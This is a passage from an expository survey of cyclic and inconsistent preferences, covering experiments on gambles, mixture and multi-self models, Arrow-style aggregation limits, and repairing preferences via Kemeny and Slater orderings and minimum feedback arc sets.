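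In a later version with 2007 prices, the gambles ran in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $22.40. Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person might choose between them by the size of the prize but choose between the two ends of the series by the chance of winning, which would produce a cycle.

Tversky treated a participant as preferring whichever gamble they chose most of the time. He found violations of weak stochastic transitivity and concluded that people could have intransitive preferences. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one violation was significant. Few people noticed. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. (A Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues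 in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion again, but it did not consider mixtures of orderings.)

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that the weak test is the wrong one, because someone whose preferences vary can fail it even if they have a consistent ordering at every moment. They tested the triangle inequality instead. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it, but only one participant's violation was statistically significant, and another's was borderline (p = 0.05).

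The same researchers then ran the experiment on 18 students without screening them. Each student compared every pair 20 times in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's originals updated to current prices, a set in which all the gambles had equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. The triangle inequality failed in 18 of the 54 resulting sets of choices, but only two failures were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance if nobody had cyclic preferences.

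However, both significant failures came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. Chance would rarely produce two results that strong in one student out of 18. A more natural reading is that most students showed no detectable cycle and one may have had a real cycle.

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled answers across people, and only four violated the triangle inequality significantly. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence, because pooled percentages describe a population, not any one person.

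Counting cycles alone would have been misleading. Each student's choices, taken round by round, give 200 sets of three gambles, and someone choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in about 50 of them. One student produced 55 cycles, yet that student's choices still fitted a mixture of orderings. Cycles that run mostly in one direction aren't proof of cyclic preferences either. If a person with a consistent ordering errs on 20% of choices, whatever the pair, each set of three has a 12.8% chance of producing a cycle in one direction and a 3.2% chance of producing one in the other.

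### How much can a passed test show?

The triangle test can miss real cycles. If someone's preferences run in a circle but they choose against them at the same rate on every pair, their total is 3 × (1 − error rate). When the error rate is one third or more, the total is at most 2, so they pass the test.

Small violations are also hard to detect. The person with choice probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60% has a true total only 0.1 above the limit, but with 20 repetitions of each pair, the estimated total would have a standard error of about 0.17. An experimenter would need around 230 repetitions per pair to reduce the standard error to half of that 0.1 difference. In simulations, Regenwetter and colleagues' test detected 76.6% of violations with 20 repetitions, but they drew those violations at random from all the possibilities, and many were much larger than this one.

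*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) focuses on the assumption that a person draws a new ordering for every choice. Their preferences might instead stay the same for a whole session and change only between sessions. The difference matters because choice percentages don't show which answers were given in the same session. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in two sessions out of three, and reverses all three choices in the third. Each probability around the cycle is 2/3, the same as in an equal mixture of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB. But this person's choices are cyclic in every session, which can be seen only by looking at each session's answers together.

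The reanalyses show that the traditional evidence for cycles was much weaker than its reputation suggested. They don't show that human preferences are consistent, and Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit the same data.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles with lotteries based on the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. The paradox is that "likely to pay more than" can itself be cyclic. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

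- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

If we draw a prize independently from each lottery, A pays more than B, B pays more than C, and C pays more than A, each with probability 5/9. All three pay 5 on average. Someone who always chooses the more likely winner will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and could explain why.

According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Butler and Pogrebna found evidence of cyclic preferences using both the weak test and the triangle inequality, but Birnbaum later reanalysed the same choices and argued that a mixture of orderings combined with errors could explain them. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, disputes this account of the reanalysis and says that Birnbaum's results generally support the original evidence.

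### When two models predict the same choices

Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) prove in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* that a large class of cyclic preference models predicts the same choice probabilities as a class of transitive ones, which helps explain why such disputes are hard to settle.

In the cyclic models, each option has a value, but its attractiveness can also depend on the values of the other options. Flat A might look spacious beside B but expensive beside C, and such shifts can produce a cycle. The person chooses each option with a probability proportional to its attractiveness.

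In the transitive model, the values don't interact. The person chooses the probabilities p that maximise

Σ v(a)p(a) − C(p),

where v(a) is the value of option a and C is a convex function that acts as a cost. This is a perturbed utility model. Without the cost, the person would always take the option with the highest value, and the cost can make it better to spread their choices. If C(p) is the sum of p(a) ln p(a), for instance, the result for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula.

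The equivalence holds for cyclic models in which the probabilities change continuously with the values and satisfy a condition called cyclic monotonicity. Despite its name, this condition does not rule out cyclic preferences. It concerns what happens when the values themselves change. For any series of value assignments v¹, v², …, vᵏ that then returns to v¹, it requires

Σᵢ Σₐ pₐ(vⁱ)(vₐⁱ − vₐⁱ⁺¹) ≥ 0.

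The condition implies that improving an option without changing the others never makes the person choose it less often. Fosgerau and Rehbeck show that a continuous cyclic model meets the condition if and only if some perturbed utility model gives the same choice probabilities.

This does not contradict the triangle inequality. The proof treats each set of available options separately, so the cost function for A and C can differ from the one for A and B. A person whose values put A first and C last could then choose C over A 60% of the time because the cost function for that pair penalises choosing A. In a mixture, however, the same orderings have to account for every pair.

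The 90–60–60 pattern is therefore evidence of a cycle only if we limit how the perturbation can vary between pairs. Without such a limit, we cannot distinguish the two explanations from choices alone, however many times the person repeats them. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest adding other data, such as decision times or brain imaging, though these also require assumptions.

### Evidence from decision times

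Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use decision times to look for cycles that noise cannot explain. People usually choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they like the options about equally. If cycles came from mistakes, most cycles should include at least one slow choice.

The formal test compares how often the person chose x and how often they chose y within each time limit. If they chose x at least as often as y within every limit, and if stronger preferences produce faster choices, then they must weakly prefer x to y on average in any model that fits the data. The preference is strict if they chose x more often within at least one limit. The test allows errors to differ from pair to pair. It also allows preferences to change, because the average utility differences across several consistent orderings cannot form a cycle, even when the majority choices do.

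The test was applied to data from two earlier experiments on gambles. In the first, 60 people faced 20 pairs 48 times each. In the second, 30 people faced ten pairs 20 times each in a brain scanner. Three of the gambles in the scanner study were A (a 41% chance of $400), B (a 38% chance of $425) and C (a 35% chance of $450). One participant chose A over B in 65% of trials, B over C in 90%, and C over A in 60%. These proportions add up to 2.15, and the decision times confirmed all three preferences. Another participant's majority choices also formed a cycle, but the decision times did not confirm one of the three preferences, so that case was counted as inconclusive.

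The test could establish every preference in only 21% of the loops of options in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these loops, an average of 19% per participant were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The most frequent cycles involved a series of small trade-offs, such as accepting a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, followed by one large trade-off in the opposite direction.

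Alós-Ferrer and colleagues overstate their result when they say it settles the debate. Their conclusion depends on decision time reliably tracking strength of preference, which it might not do if a person uses a quick rule for some pairs and a slow one for others. The theorem also concerns exact probabilities and time distributions, whereas a 60% share in the scanner study is an estimate from 12 choices out of 20. Still, this is better evidence than the older percentages, because it allows for forms of noise that earlier tests had to assume away. Some people probably do have real cycles among closely matched gambles, but we can infer much less from this evidence about how common cycles are when people choose flats or jobs.

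### Changes over days and weeks

Experiments that take place in one or two sittings can't show how preferences change over longer periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

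On average, participants' answers differed from their own most common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. These figures include changes both within and between sessions. Answers were least stable when each patient had several advantages over the other, and when a model fitted to the person's other answers gave the two patients similar scores. An independent-noise model would predict this pattern.

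The survey did not look for cycles, but these error rates would be enough to create them. A person with a consistent ordering who made independent mistakes on 6% of comparisons would give cyclic answers for about 6% of sets of three options. At a 20% error rate, they would do so for 16%.

Some of the instability did not look like noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random mistakes at a constant rate would not cause this decline. Some participants seemed to consider fewer features over time, while others varied without a clear direction. A cycle assembled from answers given on different days may therefore combine preferences the person never held at the same time.

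## Can inconsistency come from several consistent orderings inside one agent?

A person can have cyclic preferences even if each thing they care about gives a consistent ordering, as Mr Jones did when he compared three properties by cost, space and location. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785 for elections, where each ranking belongs to a different voter. The table applies Mr Jones's three rankings to someone choosing among flats A, B and C.

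| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost: A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Space: B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Location: C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

A different two of the three orderings agree on each question, so the majority answers form a cycle. If D comes last in all three orderings, the majority preferences are exactly the six in the running example.

The person might follow one ordering at a time, each for a random third of their choices. This is a mixture of orderings, and it gives each preference in the cycle a probability of two-thirds. Or they might consult all three orderings every time and go with the majority, in which case they would always choose A over B. Asking the same question repeatedly distinguishes the mixture from the majority rule, since only the majority rule violates the triangle inequality.

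The majority rule produces a cycle because it ignores how much better one flat is than another. If the person scored each flat on cost, space and location and added the scores, each flat would have a single total, and totals can't form a cycle. So the sums of 9, 2 and 1 in the running example can't come from adding three sets of scores.

### One ordering at a time

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, look at choices from menus of any size. They explain a person's choices with a list of orderings, where the option chosen from each menu is the best one there according to at least one ordering on the list. Their first example comes from Luce and Raiffa. A customer orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. No single ordering fits both choices, but a list of two does. A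 natural reason for the switch is that the customer may take frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak.

Two orderings are also enough to produce a cycle among three flats. The ordering A, B, C explains choosing A over B and B over C, while C, A, B explains choosing C over A.

The trouble is that with N options, N − 1 orderings can account for every possible pattern of choice. The proof starts with an option b that the person does not choose when everything is available. For each other option a, there is an ordering with a first and b second. If the person chooses some a from a menu, the ordering with a first explains it. If they choose b, the menu must lack some option x, and the ordering with x first and b second makes b the best option available.

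With four flats, then, three orderings can fit any choices, including choices made by rolling dice. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 orderings tends to zero. So choices can refute the model only if the modeller limits the number of orderings in advance or specifies when each one applies.

The smallest number of orderings that explains a person's choices also need not match anything in their head. Someone who always chooses the second-cheapest wine has one ranking, by price, and a simple rule. Kalai and colleagues show that explaining this behaviour takes log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is four for a list of 16 wines. Explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale would take more than 40 orderings for 100 candidates, though the habit would be better explained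 by the voter being pulled in two opposite directions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting orderings is crude, and that the dinner example is convincing partly because it is easy to say when each ordering applies.

### Orderings that vote

In Green and Hojman's model (*Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, 2015), all the orderings influence every choice. Each has a weight, and the person combines them with something like a voting rule. The main condition is monotonicity: if the person would choose an option, they still choose it after it moves up in one of the orderings and nothing else changes. The rule must also treat all options alike and respond continuously to the weights. Rules that award points for first place, second place and so on satisfy these conditions.

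Suppose someone is dividing a dollar with a stranger and can keep all of it, 75 cents or 50 cents. A selfish ordering with a weight of 60% ranks these from most to least money kept, and a generous ordering with a weight of 40% ranks them the other way. When only two divisions are available, the person follows the selfish ordering because it has more weight. When all three are available, suppose each ordering gives its first choice 1 point, its second 0.7 and its last 0, and these points are multiplied by the ordering's weight and added up. Keeping the whole dollar scores 0.6, keeping 75 cents scores 0.7, and splitting the dollar equally scores 0.4. The person therefore keeps 75 cents, although they would have kept the whole dollar if those were the only two options. Psychologists have observed this pattern and call it the compromise effect.

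Two orderings can't produce a cycle in this model. A monotonic rule picks whichever of two options has more weight behind it, so the heavier ordering prevails when the two disagree. When they agree, the choice matches both. Every pairwise choice therefore follows the heavier ordering, which is consistent. A cycle needs at least three orderings here, but only two in Kalai and colleagues' model, where a different ordering can apply to each menu.

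A single reliable cycle would therefore refute the two-ordering version. Many popular accounts of inner conflict, such as reason against emotion or self-interest against generosity, have just two sides. If these accounts use a monotonic rule, they cannot explain the cyclic preferences that some people seem to have among closely matched gambles.

Without a limit on the orderings, however, the model has the same problem as multiple rationales. Green and Hojman prove that almost every monotonic rule can generate any pattern of choice if one can freely choose the orderings and their weights. They see this flexibility as a possible strength, because experiments have found every basic pattern with three options, but they accept that choice data alone cannot reject the general model. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (2015), Ambrus and Rozen similarly find that even if a researcher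 knows exactly how a person combines their preferences, the model typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited. The number of selves needed to guarantee an explanation rises linearly with a measure of how often the choices violate ordinary consistency.

### Subagents with vetoes

John Wentworth's post *Why Subagents?* replaces the vote with a veto. It models an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member objects. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other topping. The committee will add either topping to a plain pizza, but it won't swap one for the other.

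Such a committee has gaps in its preferences but never a cycle. Suppose it could trade flat A for B, B for C, and C for A, with at least one strict improvement along the way. No member's utility could fall at any step, and at least one member's would have to rise. But the committee would end up with the flat it started with, so every member's utility would have to be unchanged. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore can't be modelled as a veto committee of any size.

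Wentworth also argues the converse, that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles. The minimum number of members is the order dimension of the preference relation, which is two for the pizza. For the flats, the committee could have one member for each of the orderings by cost, space and location. All three prefer A, B and C to D, so the committee will leave D for any other flat. It will then not move again, because at least one member objects to each further move. Keeping only the uncontested preferences gives the same result.

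Some apparent inconsistencies fit the model once we include the agent's history. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after reaching New York from Washington, but prefers Boston after reaching New York from Philadelphia. Treating the two arrivals in New York as different options removes the conflict, as it did for the three Californian cities. He suggests that human behaviour, which often depends on what came before, approximates the choices of such a committee.

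A reader of the post worries that this proves too little, since having preferences with gaps but no cycles is far from having several agents in one's head. Wentworth replies that avoiding cycles is already a demanding condition, and conjectures that minds meeting it would evolve more easily with real subagents than without them. That conjecture goes beyond the formal result, which concerns only behaviour. A single agent that could not compare pepperoni with mushrooms would make the same choices.

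Wentworth changed his mind about whether these committees are stable. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members have a reason to complete their joint preferences. In their example, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. If trades come one at a time, these vetoes can leave them with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

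They can do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another, and they choose the probabilities so that anchovy is as likely as before. Overall, the contract only makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, which both want. When both give up their vetoes, their joint ranking of the three toppings is complete, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

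Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in this argument, including that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they must agree about which offers are likely. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen argues that such a contract is unnecessary because his choice rule already protects an agent with gaps in its preferences from dominated plans. Wentworth objects in the comments that after picking a plan, this agent would act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that picking a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick another if it faced the same choice again.

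The contract would not help the person choosing a flat in any case. It requires two options that the members rank the same way, and a third that they can't jointly compare with either. The members agree only that A, B and C are better than D, so every pair they agree on includes D, and they can jointly compare D with every other flat. The argument therefore gives the committee no reason to settle the order of A, B and C.

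### Conflict between successive selves

The orderings may also belong to the same person at different times. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value for each extra week of delay. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward delayed by t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, where k measures impatience. Its value falls steeply over the first few weeks and more slowly after that. niplav cites experiments that found this pattern in people and pigeons.

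Suppose k is 1 per week, which makes the person very impatient but keeps the arithmetic simple. They can have $60 on a given day or $100 a week later.

| When the person chooses | Value of the $60 | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the $60 is due | 60/5 = 12 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| On the day the $60 is due | 60 | 100/2 = 50 |

Four weeks before the $60 is due, the hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait another week for the $100, but on the day they prefer the $60. The switch comes half a week before the $60 is due. An exponential discounter would never switch, because they would always be comparing $60 with $100 multiplied by the fraction of value that remains after a week's delay. Hyperbolic discounting also allows reversals in only one direction. Someone who preferred the $60 well in advance and the $100 nearer the time would refute it, provided nothing else had changed.

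The person has one consistent ordering four weeks ahead and a different one on the day, so there is no cycle at either time. The contradiction appears only when someone treats both answers as one set of preferences.

What the person does next depends on whether they foresee the reversal. A naive person expects to stick to the plan. Four weeks ahead, they would pay a small fee to swap a claim on the $60 for a claim on the $100, and on the day they would pay another fee to swap back. A sophisticated person knows they will give in, so they refuse to pay the first fee. But they would pay up to $4.67 in advance (the difference between 16.67 and 12) for an arrangement that locked in the $100. Paying for such an arrangement is evidence that a person isn't completely naive. The sophisticated person's preferences still reverse, and without the arrangement they end up with the $60 too.

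Planner–doer models describe this conflict as a game between a planner, who cares about the person's whole future, and a series of doers, who each care only about the present. The planner can remove a temptation beforehand or make an effort to restrain the doer. If the planner values $60 and $100 at face value, restraint is worthwhile when the effort is less bad than losing $40. The model therefore predicts that people resist more often when the stakes are higher or resistance is easier. It also predicts that they will sometimes pay to have fewer options, which someone with a fixed utility function over what they end up with would have no reason to do. Green and Hojman point out that in such game models the selves are specified in advance rather than inferred from choices, which makes the models easier to test.

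The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, explains self-control without a separate planner. In his account, people predict their future behaviour from what they do now, which allows a kind of contract between successive selves. Suppose a person faces the choice between $60 now and $100 next week today and in each of the next three weeks, and believes that today's choice will set the pattern. Taking the $60 every time is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 to them today. Waiting every time is worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3, so they wait, although they would take the $60 if today's choice stood alone.

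This works only while there are later choices to protect, so the last self in a known series has no reason to keep the contract. It also depends on what the person expects of themselves. Ainslie accepts that his theory therefore can't predict a unique preference from the incentives alone, which makes the theory hard to refute.

### Repair as settling a disagreement

If a person's inconsistency comes from several consistent orderings, there is no mistake to find and correct. In the running example, the person prefers C to A because they follow space and location over cost. To repair the inconsistency, someone has to decide how much each ordering should count, as a committee would.

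An obvious method is to average the utilities. Suppose the person scores the flats from 0 to 100 on each standard:

| Flat | Cost | Space | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| B | 95 | 100 | 20 | 215 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 100 | 240 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority of the columns still gives the cycle, but the totals give the consistent ordering C, B, A, D. But this result depends on whether a point means the same in every column. Doubling every space score wouldn't change how the person chooses on space alone, even between gambles, yet it puts B first with 315 to C's 300. Multiplying the cost scores by nine puts A first. A utility function has no natural unit, so the scores within one column don't determine how its points compare with those in another.

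Fixing the unit by giving each ordering's best flat 100 and its worst flat 0, as the table does, makes the scale depend on which flats are on the list. If someone else rents D, the worst remaining flat in each column scores 0. The cost scores for A, B and C become 100, 75 and 0, the space scores 0, 100 and 50, and the location scores 50, 0 and 100. The totals are now 150, 175 and 150, so the person's first choice changes from C to B, even though D was last on every standard.

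Using only the rankings avoids the problem of units but runs into Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of orderings, and we want a rule that turns any combination of these orderings into one consistent ordering. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If every ordering ranks x above y, so does the result.
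- How the result ranks x and y depends only on how the orderings rank x and y, and not on where they put other options. (This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- No single ordering always gets its way.

Majority voting on pairs meets the three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a consistent ordering, as Condorcet's example shows. Awarding points for each place in each ranking does produce one, but the order of two flats can then depend on where a third is ranked.

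Some later work relaxes the requirements on the combined preference. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, find conditions under which a rule can treat all individuals equally and satisfy Arrow's other requirements, in a setting where the options include mixtures of the original ones. They require only that there is always a best option, not that the combined preference is transitive. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, also find that impossibility results of this kind depend crucially on how much consistency one demands. A guaranteed best option may be enough for someone who only needs to choose a flat, but it doesn't help someone who wants a consistent ordering, because they were trying to restore transitivity.

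Knowing how strongly each ordering favours one option over another is not enough either. Chichilnisky, in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, takes these intensities into account and finds that, with finitely many options, no continuous rule both treats individuals equally and respects unanimity. Adding up the columns of the table avoids this result only by assuming that points in different columns are already comparable.

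Letting one ordering decide everything is less objectionable inside a person than in a society. Many people would be content for their planner to overrule their doers. But this still favours the planner, and a person's preference for $60 on the day is no less consistent than the preference for $100 they held a month earlier. Treating the preference for $60 as a bias requires assuming that the earlier preference reflects what the person really values.

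If we have to infer the orderings from the person's choices, we may also be unable to tell which option comes out on top. Suppose the orderings A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B have weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. Majority voting on pairs gives the usual cycle, and awarding two points for first place and one for second puts A on top. If B, C, A has the 40% instead and the other two have 30% each, the cycle is the same but B comes out on top. The person's answers about the flats fit both sets of weights equally well. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, deal with this by working out every set of preferences that could explain the choices, then calculating upper and lower bounds on how much better or worse off a change would leave the person.

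## Which consistent ordering overturns the fewest comparisons?

If we can't tell from a person's answers which inner orderings produced them, we can still use a repair rule that relies only on the answers. One such rule is to choose the consistent ordering that overturns the fewest answers.

### Distance between a preference relation and an ordering

An agent's preferences can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option the agent ranks below it. A consistent ordering of n options without ties is a graph with exactly one arrow for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs and no cycle. The edit distance between two graphs with the same options is the number of arrows that must be added or removed to turn one into the other. Adding a missing preference takes one edit, and reversing an existing one takes two, because the old arrow must be removed and the opposite one added.

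A graph with exactly one arrow between every two options is a tournament, and the running example is one. A Slater order is a consistent ordering that reverses as few arrows of a tournament as possible. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, also gives each option a Slater score, which is the smallest number of arrows one must reverse to remove all cycles and put that option on top. Flats A, B and C each score 1. D scores 4, because putting it first reverses three preferences and still leaves the cycle to break. (Economists have a related measure for choices from larger menus, the swaps index.)

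A Kemeny order takes strength into account. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 as a way to combine several people's rankings. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, and a Kemeny order has the smallest total distance to all the rankings. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why this is the same problem as reversing arrows. Whichever way the combined ranking orders a pair, it disagrees with at least the minority on that pair. If it goes against the majority, it also disagrees with the majority's surplus of votes, or margin. So

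total distance = a constant + the sum of the margins overturned.

For Mr Jones's three rankings by cost, space and location, the constant is 3, because one ranking disagrees with the majority on each of the three pairs in the cycle. The ordering A, B, C overturns one majority, which has a margin of 1, so its total is 4.

The same sum makes sense for one person if we replace the margins with strengths. The problem is also mathematically the same, because any set of weights that are all even or all odd can arise as margins in some group of rankings. Doubling the six sums in the running example makes them all even and doesn't change which ordering is best.

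### Breaking the cycles and filling the gaps

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows that includes at least one from every cycle, so removing it leaves no cycles. niplav proves that two steps produce all the orderings at the smallest edit distance:

1. Remove a feedback arc set with as few arrows as possible.
2. Fill the gaps in any way that respects the remaining arrows.

If there are several smallest sets, one does this for each of them.

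The proof comes down to counting. Let m be the number of arrows in the preference graph (ignoring any from an option to itself) and N the number in a consistent ordering, n(n − 1)/2. If we remove r arrows, m − r remain, so we have to add N − (m − r). The total number of edits is

r + N − (m − r) = 2r + N − m.

N and m are the same for every ordering, so the nearest orderings are those that require removing the fewest arrows. The removed arrows must form a feedback arc set, because the remaining arrows all belong to an ordering without cycles. Conversely, if we remove any feedback arc set, some consistent ordering contains all the remaining arrows. The smallest possible r is therefore the size of the smallest feedback arc set.

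For the same reason, weighting removals differently from additions doesn't change which orderings are nearest, as long as the final ordering has no ties. With a weight of 1.5 on removals, which a reader of niplav's earlier draft suggested, the total becomes 2.5r + N − m, which is still smallest when r is smallest.

Because the rule doesn't allow ties, it leaves a consistent ordering unchanged only if that ordering has none. It treats the two opposite arrows of an indifference as a cycle. Someone who ranks A first and is indifferent between B and C already has a consistent ordering, but the rule replaces it with two others: A, B, C and A, C, B. Some versions of Kemeny's problem do allow ties, including the one in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026), where a "bucket" is a group of tied options.

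niplav's results come from a forum post, not a peer-reviewed paper, and niplav's own summary gives its confidence as "likely". Readers can check the theorem above by hand, but the post's statistics and conjectures need more caution.

### The nearest orderings of the flats

The table shows what each ordering with D last overturns.

| Ordering | Preferences overturned | Number | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
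| A, B, C, D | C over A | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B, D | C over A; B over C | 2 | 3 |
| B, C, A, D | A over B | 1 | 9 |
| B, A, C, D | A over B; C over A | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A, D | A over B; B over C | 2 | 11 |

Each place that D moves up adds 1 to the number and 4 to the total strength.

Counting reversals gives a tie between ABCD, BCAD and CABD. Weighting them by strength favours ABCD, which overturns preferences worth a total of 1. ABCD would still win even if the preference for A over B were worth 1.50 instead of 9. But if the person would pay 3 instead of 1 to swap A for C, CABD would win with a total of 2.

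With a single cycle, dropping the weakest preference always minimizes the total strength of the preferences removed. This can fail when cycles overlap. Suppose someone prefers A to B with strength 3, B to both C and E with strength 5 each, and both C and E to A with strength 2 each. Dropping the weakest preference in each cycle removes a total strength of 2 + 2 = 4, but dropping the preference for A over B, which both cycles share, breaks them both and removes only 3. Shea-Blymyer and Young's *Inspectable Incrementality in Minimum Feedback Arc Set Solving* also gives a graph with three cycles in which repeatedly removing the weakest arrow doesn't find the best repair.

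### Ties between orderings

Ties are common under edit distance. If the agent has compared nothing, every ordering requires the same number of additions, so all n! orderings tie. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports how many orderings tie on average, using every possible graph with up to five options and samples of larger graphs.

| Options | Average number of nearest orderings | Graphs with only one |
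|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 (sample) | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 (sample) | 36.4 | 4% |

niplav conjectures that the average grows without limit. It roughly doubles with each extra option, which supports the conjecture, but these graphs are not typical of people's preferences. When every graph counts equally, an average of half the pairs are either gaps or indifferences. If the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, the average is only 1.5 for both three and four options. Most of the ties in the table therefore come from missing or level comparisons, not from cycles.

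Ties for the best ranking also occur in voting. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) gives an example with eight candidates and four votes, in which eight rankings tie as the nearest to the votes. Some put candidate 2 first and others candidate 3.

niplav suggests choosing among tied orderings by treating them as votes. This fails for the flats. The three tied orderings rank the top flats exactly as Mr Jones's three standards do, so a majority vote among them brings back the original cycle. Awarding points for each place gives A, B and C the same score. HodgeRank, the other method niplav examines, avoids returning several orderings by fitting a utility function and accepting ties between options.

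### What survives the repair

Both versions of the rule preserve complete domination, so A, B and C stay above D. If an ordering put D above any of the other flats, D would be directly above one of them. Swapping those two would change only that comparison and restore a preference the person stated, so the ordering before the swap couldn't have been nearest. The same argument works for groups of any size, because any ordering that broke the domination would have to put some member of the lower group directly above a member of the upper group.

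Removing D therefore can't change how the rule ranks A, B and C. This is an advantage over adding up scores rescaled to the flats on offer, where removing D changed the winner. Voting theorists call this property the Extended Condorcet Criterion. Phung and Hamel use it to split a large problem into groups, solve each group separately and join the results.

But the rule can reverse preferences that seem consistent on their own. In an example from niplav, with the letters changed, someone prefers W to both X and Y, prefers X and Y to Z, and prefers Z to W. They have never compared X with Y. Both cycles include the preference for Z over W. The only orderings that overturn the fewest comparisons are W, X, Y, Z and W, Y, X, Z, and both reverse that preference. If the person were sure about Z over W and had guessed the rest, the rule would still reverse their firmest preference, because it only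 counts comparisons.

One might at least want every consistent part of someone's preferences to survive in one of the orderings a rule returns. niplav gives the example of a person whose preferences are consistent among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. Call a set of options a consistent subset if the person's preferences among them form a consistent ordering, and adding any other option would make the preferences inconsistent. Each consistent subset should then keep its ordering in at least one of the results. In the earlier example, Z and W form such a subset, so the edit-distance rule fails this condition.

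No rule can meet this condition and always return a manageable number of orderings. The proof uses k groups of three options. The preferences within each group form a cycle, and the agent prefers each option to every option in the groups below.

- A consistent subset contains exactly two options from each group. Three would form a cycle, and if there were fewer than two, one could add another. Each group offers three possible pairs, so there are 3^k consistent subsets.
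- Any consistent ordering agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a group, so it preserves at most 2^k of these subsets.
- Preserving all of them therefore takes at least 3^k/2^k = 1.5^k orderings.

For ten groups this means at least 58 orderings, and for 100 groups at least about 4 × 10^17. With n = 3k options, the minimum number grows roughly like 1.145^n, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in n, so a program that writes out all the orderings would need more than polynomial time. niplav notes that a compact description might avoid this, since listing three pairs for each group is enough to describe all the consistent subsets.

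On small graphs, the edit-distance rule usually preserves consistent subsets. The average chance that one of its orderings keeps a given subset is 98% with four options, 97% with five and 93% in a sample of graphs with seven. niplav conjectures that this chance falls to zero as graphs get larger, but a drop of five percentage points is little evidence for that. The table reporting these averages also needs checking, because for three to five options its percentages of graphs in which every subset survives don't match the counts printed beside them.

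### How hard it is to find the nearest ordering

Finding a nearest ordering is NP-hard, which means that a method whose running time grew only polynomially with the number of options would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Hecht (2017) notes in *Exact Localisations of Feedback Sets* that finding a smallest feedback arc set in an arbitrary graph is a classic NP-hard problem, going back to Richard Karp's work in 1972. Tournaments are a more restricted class of graphs, and nobody proved that the problem is NP-hard for them until 2006. niplav's proof for edit distance relies on that result. In a tournament, edit distance is twice the number of reversals, so any method for finding the nearest ordering would also find a Slater order.

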